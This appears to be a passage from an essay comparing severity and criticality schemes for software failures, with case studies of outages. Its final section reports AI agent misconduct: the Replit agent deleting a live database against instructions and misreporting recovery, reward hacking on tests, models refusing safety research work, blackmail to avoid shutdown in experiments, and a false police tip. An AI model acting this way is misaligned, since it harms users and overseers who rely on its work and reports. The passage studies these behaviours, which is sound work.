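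The strongest reason to keep the grades apart is that endangering people requires an extra layer of consent. NASA lets projects drop or relax requirements if the right authorities approve and a responsible manager formally accepts the risk. If the change puts people in danger, those people, or their official spokesperson and chain of command, must also agree to take the risk. A manager can accept the possible loss of a probe on the agency's behalf, but must get this further agreement before risking a technician's eyesight. If a project recorded only one combined grade, its managers could not tell from it when they needed that agreement.

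### ECSS and its shared severity table

European space projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), published by the European Space Agency (ESA). Dependability, which covers whether a mission works, has its own standard, ECSS (2017), and so does safety, ECSS (2017). But the two disciplines share one severity scheme, which ECSS (2009) lists among the changes in an earlier edition of the safety standard. Its main entries are:

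| Severity | Effects on the mission | Effects on people and surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Failure that spreads to other systems | Death, life-threatening or permanently disabling injury, severe environmental damage |
| 2. Critical | Loss of mission | Temporarily disabling injury, major environmental damage, major damage to property |
| 3. Major | Major degradation of the mission | None listed |
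| 4. Minor or negligible | Minor degradation of the mission | None listed |

The table has a column for each kind of loss, so engineers can see which one they are dealing with. They cannot give a lost mission the top grade just because the mission was valuable. In this scheme, a death always ranks as worse than a lost mission, whatever the mission cost.

Engineers combine the two kinds of loss at the next step, when they assign each piece of software a category from A to D. Software belongs in category A if its failure could have catastrophic consequences and there is no safeguard to prevent them. With a suitable safeguard, such as a hardware backup or an operating procedure, it can move down to B. Software also belongs in category B if its failure could lose the mission and there is no safeguard. A supplier therefore cannot tell from a category B label whether a software failure could kill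 an astronaut if the backup also fails, or could make a probe miss its planet.

A shared table also needs to allow for some missions mattering more than others. ESA does this with a second scale, separate from its scale for the consequences of failure, that grades how much a mission is worth. According to an ESA presentation, the agency's directors settled on four mission classes in January 2024. Alpha missions are flagships with budgets above €400 million and planned lifetimes of more than seven years, and ESA aims to meet their performance targets "whatever it takes". For Delta missions, ESA delegates almost everything to industry. The directors also endorsed versions of the ECSS product assurance standards adapted to these classes.

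### Injury and money in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E (2012), has a more direct way of comparing injuries with other losses. It gives them dollar thresholds:

| Severity | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
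| 3. Marginal | At least one lost working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury without a lost working day | Minimal impact | Below $100,000 |

An accident needs to match only one entry in a row of the severity table to receive that row's grade. Engineers then combine the severity with an estimate of how likely the accident is, and the result helps determine who has the authority to accept the risk. For software, they also consider how much control the program has over the hardware.

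The table's top grade has no upper limit, so one death, a thousand deaths and a $10 million repair bill all get the same grade. This doesn't mean the table values a life at $10 million. The lower rows are stranger, because one person who spends a month in hospital and recovers completely would count as marginal, the same as a loss of a few hundred thousand dollars. The hospital threshold for a critical injury is three people.

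Financial loss is also a poor measure of how badly a mission failed. Under MIL-STD-882E's monetary thresholds, the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter would count as catastrophic because it was expensive, while the loss of a cheap satellite that was vital to an operation might count as only marginal. The standard covers only accidents that injure people or damage equipment, property or the environment, so it would not grade the failure of a surveillance drone that returned undamaged but without the photographs a commander needed.

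### Missions and individuals in FIPS 199

US federal agencies use another combined scale for the security of their information systems. FIPS 199, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2004, has three levels of impact:

| Impact | The organisation's mission | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It can perform its primary functions, but noticeably less effectively | Minor harm |
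| Moderate | It can perform its primary functions, but significantly less effectively | Significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | It cannot perform one or more of its primary functions | Death or life-threatening injury |

The same levels cover damage to an organisation's assets and financial loss, which can be minor, significant or major. As in the military table, the worst effect determines the level.

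FIPS 199 has separate scales for different kinds of failure, but not for who gets hurt. An agency rates the impact of losing a system's confidentiality (outsiders see the data), integrity (someone alters it), and availability (users can't get to it). In one of the standard's examples, a power plant's sensor data doesn't need to be secret, but altered or missing data could have a high impact.

FIPS 200 (2006) then removes that separation by making the highest of the three ratings the level for the whole system. That level sets the system's starting list of security controls. The power plant's control system is high-impact overall. So is an ambulance dispatch system, where an outage could kill someone, and a tax agency's filing system, if an outage would stop the agency from collecting tax. All three start with the same list of controls, although agencies can adjust it.

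A single grade makes some sense for setting minimum security controls. An intruder who gets in through a weak password can cause a failed task or a physical injury, and a stronger login protects against both. Keeping two grades would achieve little if they led to the same precautions.

The lost probe and the eye injury show how much depends on who drew up the table:

| Scheme | Probe worth $125 million, lost for good | Technician loses the sight of one eye |
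|---|---|---|
| NASA | Class B, may not be safety-critical | Class D, safety-critical |
| ECSS | Critical | Catastrophic |
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic | Critical |
| FIPS 199, if an intruder caused it | High | Moderate |

ECSS ranks the injury above the lost probe, and the two American tables rank it below. Each result follows correctly from its scheme. Ranking different losses on one scale requires someone to decide how losing an eye compares with losing a spacecraft, and the committees decided differently. A single scale has the advantage that the committees make this decision in advance. Two separate grades might leave it to a project manager who is late and over budget, and who could make a worse trade-off.

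### Leveson's list of losses

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), does not start with a severity scale. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and her colleague John Thomas treat a loss as losing something that stakeholders value and consider unacceptable to lose. Losses include death, injury, property damage, loss of mission and loss of reputation. One of their sample lists also includes loss of customer satisfaction.

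After listing the losses, analysts identify the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the control structure, showing which people and machines instruct which others and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask how it could create a hazard if it is missing when needed, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they look for what might cause each of these problems.

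Leveson includes missions partly because she thinks stakeholders, not engineers, should decide what is worth protecting. Her other reason comes from her theory that many accidents happen without any part breaking, because parts that each work as designed interact in a way that nobody controlled. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs had moved as expected, and the software had followed its requirements.

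An analyst would look for that flaw the same way whether or not people were on board. If two teams did separate studies, they would draw the same diagram twice and might miss conflicts between the two. The mission team needs to know, for example, if the safety team adds a rule that shuts off the engines at the first sign of a fault.

This is a good argument for a shared analysis, but it doesn't show that the losses should have the same grade. STPA lists ways that things could go wrong without estimating how likely they are. It can show that an early engine shutdown would destroy the lander, but engineers still need another scheme to decide how much evidence is enough, such as whether the shutdown software must meet 26 objectives or 71.

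Letting stakeholders choose the losses is also a problem because some of the people at risk may not be consulted. For a delivery drone, the company paying for it will help draw up the list and will care about late parcels, while the people under the flight path may be absent. Deaths will surely be listed anyway, but a longer list leaves engineers less time to spend on each loss. A bare list of losses also has no equivalent of NASA's rule that people must agree to risks to themselves.

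Leveson's STPA can help answer these objections because analysts label each hazard with the losses it could cause. A team can therefore pick out every hazard that could injure someone and treat those more strictly. An organisation could use STPA to find the hazards, then use separate grades for task failure and injury to decide what to do about them. That would keep both the benefit of a single analysis and the label that shows who is in danger.

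### When safety favours stopping and the mission favours continuing

Safety and mission success can call for opposite designs as well as different amounts of care, because safety often favours stopping a machine and the mission nearly always favours continuing. In an extreme example, the self-destruct system on Ariane 501 worked as intended, destroying the rocket before it could reach people on the ground.

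NASA defines a safe state as one in which hazards are inhibited and any dangerous actuators, such as thrusters, are in a harmless condition. A probe with its engine off meets that definition. But a probe braking to enter orbit has to keep its engine on. If the software stops the burn because of a minor fault, the probe flies past the planet. Engineers therefore often program a probe to carry on through faults during such a burn, switching to backup equipment if necessary, although at a quieter time the same faults would put it into a safe mode, in which it waits for instructions from Earth. The right response to the same fault can change from fail-safe to fail-operational and back within a few hours.

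Waiting is also dangerous for a spacecraft, which needs power and a tolerable temperature. In guidance to its software teams, NASA cites the loss of the Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, during its fourth mission extension. Five months earlier, a routine command had gone to the wrong memory address and corrupted some positioning parameters. When the spacecraft later used those parameters, it turned to an angle that overheated a battery, and the spacecraft ran out of power.

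Sometimes engineers can measure the conflict. Suppose a rocket's self-destruct system has sensing channels that each have a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real emergency and a 1 in 100 chance of raising a false alarm during a flight. If the channels fail independently, the results depend on how many there are and how many must agree:

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of destroying a healthy rocket |
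|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two channels, either can trigger | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Two channels, both must agree | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |

With two channels, engineers have to choose which loss to guard against. If they consider only injuries, they will let either channel trigger the system, which doubles the number of healthy rockets it destroys. Those losses would not affect the design's safety integrity level. If they consider only the mission, they will require both channels to agree, which doubles the chance that a stray rocket reaches a town. A third channel greatly reduces both risks, but it adds weight and cost. Engineers who grade only injuries have no reason to add it, because two channels already protect people on the ground better when either can trigger the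 system.

A single scale can also lead engineers to add the third channel, provided it ranks a lost rocket as serious enough to address. ECSS would grade the missed emergency as catastrophic if it could kill people, and the lost mission as critical. If engineers can't add a third channel, they can use that ranking to decide which failure to prioritize preventing. With two unranked scales, they would see the conflict, but the scales wouldn't help them resolve it.

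The figures are also valid only if the channels have no weakness in common, and on Ariane 501 they did. The rocket's designers had programmed each guidance unit to shut down after an error, assuming that errors would come from random hardware faults and that the backup would be healthy. Both units ran the same software, and both shut down when it received a number it could not handle. A third unit with that software would have shut down too. The Lions board thought that the units should have kept supplying their best estimate of the rocket's position and motion.

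## When does a mission failure become other people's problem?

People usually treat injury as more serious than mission failure, partly because different people bear the two losses. A rocket that breaks up over an empty ocean costs the launch company and its customer money on a venture they chose, but debris that lands on a town hurts people who never agreed to the risk and had little to gain from the launch. NASA's rule that people must consent before a project endangers them follows the same reasoning. This reasoning suggests a simple arrangement in which regulators limit injuries and leave the mission to its owner, who already has a strong reason to protect it.

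That works only if the owner bears most of the losses from a failure. A launch company usually does, but a stockbroker, phone network or hospital laboratory may not. Financial regulators now grade the continuity of some services for this reason, even where nobody could be injured.

### What a US launch licence limits

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States under Part 450 of its regulations. The limits for each launch appear in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*:

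| Who or what is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Neighbouring workers as a group | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Any one neighbouring worker | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| An aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a hit by dangerous debris |
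| A critical asset | 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its function |
| A critical payload | 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its function |

Neighbouring workers are people whose jobs keep them at the launch site, or the one next door, although they have no part in the launch. The FAA lets an operator expose each of them to ten times as much risk of becoming a casualty (being killed or seriously injured) as any other member of the public. The higher limit makes sense if consent matters, since these workers know about the launch and have chosen to work near rockets.

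The limit for the public as a whole is a sum over everything that could go wrong:

E = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

Here p is the chance of a particular failure and c is the average number of casualties it would cause. Suppose a new rocket has a 1 in 2 chance of breaking up, and no other failure could hurt anyone. Then E is 0.5c, and the operator meets the limit if a break-up would cause at most 0.0002 casualties on average. A break-up over a sufficiently empty stretch of ocean could meet that condition. None of the criteria sets a minimum chance of reaching orbit, so the FAA could license a rocket that loses its payload on half its flights.

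Reliability does matter for one requirement. Average risk can be low even when a rare failure would be disastrous, so the operator must also protect the public against events that would hurt many people at once. It can do this by using a system that ends a stray flight, by showing that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, or by demonstrating that the rocket is reliable enough. An operator with an unreliable rocket can use either of the first two methods.

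The mission also affects when a flight has to end. Operators that rely on ending stray flights must normally set limits that stop a rocket from adding to the danger once it can no longer complete a "useful mission". A rocket that can still complete one may sometimes keep flying if destroying it would do little to reduce the risk. The possible benefit of a flight is the only reason to expose people to its danger, and that reason no longer applies once the rocket can't complete a useful mission.

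The last two rows of the table suggest that regulators limit more than injuries. Federal agencies identify assets that they own or depend on, and the operator must limit the chance of disabling those assets, even if nobody would be hurt. So Part 450 leaves the operator's own mission to the operator but protects certain missions that belong to others, with a numerical limit for each.

Passengers are in the opposite position, because they can be injured but have accepted the risk. Operators must tell them about the dangers and get their written consent, and a 2024 law bars the FAA from issuing most kinds of rule for their protection until January 2028. A passenger could die on a flight that met every limit in the table. Launch licensing therefore mainly distinguishes people who accepted the risk from people who did not. This separates injury from mission failure only because most of the people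 who could be hurt did not accept the risk.

### Knight Capital and the price of other people's shares

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case against the firm, describes the causes. Knight Capital neither admitted nor denied the findings.

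The error was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, the firm installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

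When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. It turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight Capital ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The firm had two chances to limit the damage. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed those emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted trades also accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

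Knight Capital bore most of the loss. It came close to bankruptcy and paid a $12 million penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year it had merged with another firm. But the trades also moved prices for others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight Capital accounted for over half of all trading. The SEC found that some other traders got worse prices as a result and some got better ones. Part of the $460 million therefore went to whoever happened to be selling at the right moment, and some traders lost money because of a mistake they had no part in.

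The SEC had anticipated this kind of failure in the market access rule it adopted in November 2010, which Knight Capital broke. The rule requires brokers to control risks to their own finances, to other firms and to the stability of the financial system. A broker cannot escape the rule by agreeing to bear its own losses, because it cannot agree on behalf of the rest of the market.

### CrowdStrike and customers who never chose it

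In the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, much more of the loss fell on outsiders. CrowdStrike's software protects computers against attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. It runs there so it can watch for attacks from the moment the computer starts.

CrowdStrike regularly sends its software new files describing what an attack looks like. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information about what the computer was doing, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every file allowed any value for the 21st piece, so the software never tried to read it. The file sent on 19 July required a specific value, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing piece. CrowdStrike's separate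 program for checking new files did not catch the error because it was written as if all 21 pieces would be supplied.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world's total. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and lost about $380 million in revenue. Delta had chosen CrowdStrike as a supplier, but its passengers had no part in that choice, and many had probably never heard of the company.

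CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers decide when to take them. If the first stage had reached 1% of the affected devices, and engineers had stopped the release when they noticed the crashes, about 85,000 devices would have crashed. Releasing in stages limits how many people a mistake affects, much as launching over the ocean does, but it does not make the mistake less likely.

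Knight Capital and CrowdStrike also show that an owner's losses from a software failure are a poor guide to other people's losses. A company that graded its software by how much it would itself lose in a failure might give a trading program its top grade and a small update file a much lower one.

### Delayed help in the Optus outage

Outsiders can be physically harmed when a service they need in an emergency fails. On 18 September 2025, an upgrade at Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, stopped most of its customers in several states and territories from reaching Triple Zero, the national emergency number. Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an experienced executive, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, published a detailed summary.

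Engineers were upgrading a firewall, a device that filters network traffic, and one of them decided to isolate the equipment first "to err on the side of caution". This would have been harmless if someone had already redirected the traffic, but the instructions to Optus's contractor, Nokia, did not clearly say to do that. Ordinary calls were soon going through by another route, but many emergency calls failed because phones could not register with the network, which they have to do afresh for each emergency call.

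Australian phones should connect emergency calls through any available network if their own fails. Of the 605 emergency calls attempted, 84 found another route within Optus. Only 66 of the other 521, or about one in eight, reached another company's network. One possible reason, according to the review, is that Optus had set its phones to give up on a connection after 10 seconds, while other Australian companies allowed 150 to 600 seconds. Optus had shortened the time because regulators were worried that some Google phones could not retry a failed emergency call quickly enough, but the change seems to have made emergency calls less safe in a different kind of failure.

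Nokia also gave the upgrade the wrong grade, "no impact", so the upgrade skipped a deeper engineering review. It involved isolating the equipment, which none of the six earlier upgrades in the programme had done, but nobody followed up the difference. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states. Five customers rang to report the problem, but call-centre staff didn't pass on any of the reports because their script was about whether the caller was in immediate danger. The outage lasted about 14 hours, and according to the news agency AAP, 455 calls never connected.

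It is much less clear how many people died because of the outage. Chisholm, a senior official in the communications department, told a Senate committee that the failure was "linked to 3 deaths" (*Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). The three people whose deaths were first reported included an eight-week-old boy. iTnews reported in *Optus' Triple Zero failure "unlikely" to have contributed to baby's death* that police later judged the outage "unlikely" to have contributed to his death, because a relative had reached Triple Zero on another phone in the house. Manekar and Lahiri (2025), in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*, gave the total as two, as did Information Age (2026) the following July.

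Even a count of two may be too high if it should include only people whom a working phone would have saved. Soon after the outage, Shepparton News reported that nobody yet knew whether the failed calls had made a material difference. The terms of a Senate inquiry, in Parliament of Australia's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025), referred to people who died "as a result of" being unable to call, but the terms set out what the inquiry should examine and are not a medical finding.

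The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecommunications regulator, took Optus to court in July 2026. ACMA (2026) alleges that Optus committed 1,005 breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls there. Each breach carries a penalty of up to A$250,000, so the maximum total is about A$251 million. The alleged breaches are failures to connect calls, so the case does not depend on proof that anyone was hurt. The law treats the failure of this service as serious in itself, so no one has to work out who would have survived if their call had connected.

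### A shared laboratory in south-east London

Synnovis runs blood tests and other laboratory work for hospitals and family doctors, mainly in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked its computers with ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays. Synnovis could then process far fewer tests. More than 11,000 appointments were delayed, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* breaks the figure down for two large hospital trusts into 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

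The attackers broke into one company, but many organisations relied on it. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists three hospital trusts, a mental health trust, two providers of community care, and family doctors in six boroughs. A hospital whose laboratory fails can normally send samples to its neighbours, but in this case several of the neighbours used the same laboratory.

The local computer failure also affected the blood supply for the rest of the country. As a fallback, hospitals that could not match patients' blood at the usual speed gave them type O, which is safe for more people. This began to use up a supply that other hospitals needed, and the national blood service had to appeal for more type O donors.

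The evidence linking the attack to a death is firmer than in the Optus case. One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack, and the hospital investigated that patient's care. In a statement published by Patient Safety Learning, it said that several factors had contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. It did not say that the patient would have survived with a prompt result.

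A laboratory computer can contribute to a death, because doctors use its results to make decisions and the patient may not be able to wait for them. It might still look harmless on a scale that covers only a system's direct effects, because it doesn't move anything or treat anyone.

### Lost protection in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The Spanish government's inquiry and an expert panel set up by Europe's grid operators both found that the voltage had risen too high. Power stations disconnect when that happens, to protect their equipment. Many of the stations that disconnected had been holding the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and caused more. The Spanish inquiry found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage that day, and that some stations had disconnected when they should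 not have.

Disconnecting was fail-safe for each power station because it protected the owner's expensive machines, but it was disastrous for the grid. Other people lost their lights, trains and mobile phone service, and operators did not finish restoring the Spanish transmission grid until about four the next morning.

Journalists linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout. Some of the victims reportedly relied on breathing equipment at home. Three members of one family in Spain's Ourense province died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a generator they were using during the outage. A woman died in a fire that a candle may have started. Both official inquiries examined why the power failed, so neither confirms these deaths or counts any others. The blackout has the highest reported death toll of the three service failures, but its link to the deaths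 is the least well established.

The blackout caused harm directly when it cut power to the breathing equipment that kept someone alive. It caused harm indirectly through the petrol generator, a substitute for the missing service that carried a hazard the service did not have. An engineer who assumes that people will simply do without electricity will miss deaths caused by such substitutes.

### How long people can wait

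In each of these cases, whether anyone got hurt depended partly on how long the failure lasted. A service failure injures someone if it lasts longer than that person can safely wait and no adequate substitute arrives first. A person in cardiac arrest can wait a few minutes, a patient who needs an urgent blood test perhaps a few hours, and someone on a ventilator until the battery runs out. Severity scales for brakes and boilers have little need to account for waiting time, because a crash or an explosion does its damage at once.

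Availability targets do not measure how a failure affects other people. A phone network could average 99.999% availability with one 14-hour outage every 160 years or one five-minute outage every year. The second network is much better for someone reporting a house fire, because they can call again a few minutes later.

A manual fallback gives people more time, but only if it can handle the workload and does not depend on the system that failed. When the CrowdStrike file disrupted an appointment and records system at most of England's family doctors, many went back to paper, which was slow but workable. London's hospitals could not replace a laboratory with paper. Optus's fallback was in every phone but failed most of the people who needed it. The five customers who noticed could not get anybody at the company to act. Testing a fallback therefore means using it under realistic conditions.

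### How financial law grades continuity

Britain's financial regulators require banks, insurers and some other firms to identify their "important business services", those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm must set an "impact tolerance", the longest disruption that would be acceptable. A bank might decide that its customers could manage without card payments for four hours. It would then have to show that it could restore payments within that time after a severe but plausible failure, such as the loss of a data centre.

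An impact tolerance, unlike a safety integrity level, requires a firm to assume that a failure has already happened and show how quickly it could recover. A very reliable system that takes a week to repair could meet a high integrity level and still miss its impact tolerance. The two also need different evidence, because a recovery exercise reveals little about whether a program contains mistakes, and testing every condition in the code doesn't measure how long staff would need to switch to a backup.

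The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, classes a function as "critical or important" if disrupting it would seriously damage a financial firm's performance, the continuity of its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. The definition doesn't mention injury. The classification applies to the function, so an AI model that summarises the news for a bank's analysts probably doesn't support a critical function, but the same model probably does if it has to approve payments.

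A supplier that supports a bank's critical or important function must accept stricter contract terms. The contract must set precise performance targets, let the bank and its regulators inspect and audit the supplier, and give the bank enough time to move to another supplier. The bank must also have a plan for leaving the supplier, a precaution against dependence that none of the industrial safety scales would require.

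Both regimes have additional rules for suppliers that many firms share. Under DORA, European regulators can designate a technology company as a critical third-party provider and then oversee it directly. They consider how badly its failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A single bank cannot make these judgements well, because it does not know how many of its competitors use the same supplier. The hospitals that shared Synnovis might have benefited from a similar assessment, though neither regime covers them.

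The EU published its first list of 19 critical providers in November 2025. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which belong to groups that develop AI models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. Britain's regime took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any providers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

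Designating a cloud company covers only part of what a bank depends on when it uses AI. For example, banks can use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud. Regulators can examine how Amazon would keep its data centres running, but a model update could disrupt the bank's work even if every data centre stayed up. The 2025 list put Amazon under direct oversight but did not include Anthropic.

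## What counts as failure when the system itself pursues goals?

Engineers who call software mission-critical usually take its goal for granted. Everyone at NASA agreed that the Mars Climate Orbiter should reach Mars, and its navigation software only did the calculations programmers had written. An AI agent receives a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps itself, so it can fail in ways other than missing the goal.

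Suppose an ambulance service tells a dispatch agent to bring the average response time below eight minutes. Four outcomes could count as failures:

- **The agent misses the goal.** The average stays at ten minutes.
- **The agent games the goal, or follows a different one.** It lowers the average by closing slow calls early in the records, and patients wait as long as before.
- **The agent reaches the goal and harms someone on the way.** It sends crews at speed past a school, and one of them hits a child.
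- **The agent reaches a harmful goal that its user set.** Someone with access tells it to keep ambulances away from one address, and it does.

Only the missed goal is clearly a mission failure in Sommerville's sense. When the agent games the goal, the service's own figures show success, and in the last two outcomes the agent did what somebody told it to do.

### Reliability without safety

Leveson has long argued that reliability and safety are different properties. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning losses that people find unacceptable. A system can have either property without the other. An automatic shutoff that keeps shutting down a properly working boiler is unreliable but safe. The Mars Polar Lander's software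 was reliable because it followed its requirements, but it probably destroyed the lander.

Leveson's distinction separates the outcomes fairly well:

| Outcome | Is the agent reliable, going by the task it was given? | Is it safe for other people? | Effect of making it better at reaching assigned goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the goal | No | Usually, unless someone was depending on the result | Fewer failures |
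| Games the goal | It appears to be | Depends on who uses the result | Higher scores, which may mean little |
| Follows a different goal | No | Depends on the other goal | Unclear |
| Harms someone on the way | Yes | No | No protection, and perhaps more harm |
| Reaches a harmful goal | Yes | No | More harm |

### Missed goals

An agent can fail at a task by refusing to do it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the work. A laboratory that depended on those models would have lost research time, but nobody would have been hurt.

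In a better-known failure from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the database, but he did so by returning to an earlier version. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases that agents use for development from live ones.

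This was a mission failure, because the main loss fell on Lemkin's own project. But the agent's programming skill had little to do with it, since a much better programmer with the same access could have deleted the same database. Replit's remedy was to keep the agent from reaching the live data, so that it could not delete it, which is the kind of safeguard engineers prefer for boilers. The agent's false report was a separate problem, and could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

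Anthropic tests its models for this sort of behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of part of an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a new model), reports that in a test of destructive actions in production systems, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time and the final version of Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time. In another test, set in Anthropic's coding tool, evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's output and let the model continue. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests differ in other ways too, but a model that rarely starts destructive actions may still be fairly likely to continue them.

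### Gamed goals and different goals

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a model meets the literal requirements of a task but defeats its purpose. *Reward Hacking*, another part of the same online summary, describes two examples from tests of Mythos Preview. In one, the model had to speed up a program that trains a language model. It found a function that ran outside the timed part of the test and moved the computation there, so the timer measured almost nothing. In the other, the model had to forecast a series of numbers. It found the data the grader would use to check the forecasts and trained its forecasting model on that data.

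Measuring how often models cheat is harder than collecting examples, because someone has to decide which solutions were cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail an altered test, so every pass is a cheat. On a set of realistic tasks with one altered test each, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

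The evaluation organisation METR found lower rates in June 2025 on tasks that a model could solve honestly. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program. METR asked o3 afterwards, ten times, whether the user wanted it to cheat, and it answered no every time. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates. The forty-fold gap between the two sets of tasks is more likely to last, because it suggests that the rate depends heavily on what the model can see and change.

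METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and concealed something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. These numbers are not rates, because METR's own tests turned up more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it kept only the 18 it found most interesting. Most of the other cases in the catalogue came from reports that developers had chosen to publish.

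Gaming is harder for a mission's owner to deal with than an ordinary failure, because a gamed task is counted as a success. Suppose an agent solves 70 tasks out of 100 and games 15 of the other 30. It scores 85%, but about one in six of its apparent successes is false. A new version that still solves only 70 tasks but games all of the other 30 would score 100%. The owner would see an improvement, even though hidden failures had doubled from 15 to 30.

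Evidence that agents follow a wholly different goal comes mostly from scenarios that researchers invented. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall their experiments from a year earlier, in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Their new case studies include models that sabotaged code, mislabelled material, assisted fraud and coached whistleblowers. Such experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work.

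The whistleblowing case also shows that an action can be a failure for one party while protecting another. If an agent helps an employee report a real crime, it works against the employer's goal but may make the public safer. Sabotaged code is a failure for whoever requested the code, but people would judge the sabotage differently if the code were meant to hurt someone.

### A false tip to the police

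In October 2026, Philadelphia police announced that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to a website where people can report information about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

In a fairly harmless assignment described in *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a tip form. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and added that it remembered someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating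 accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting a form.

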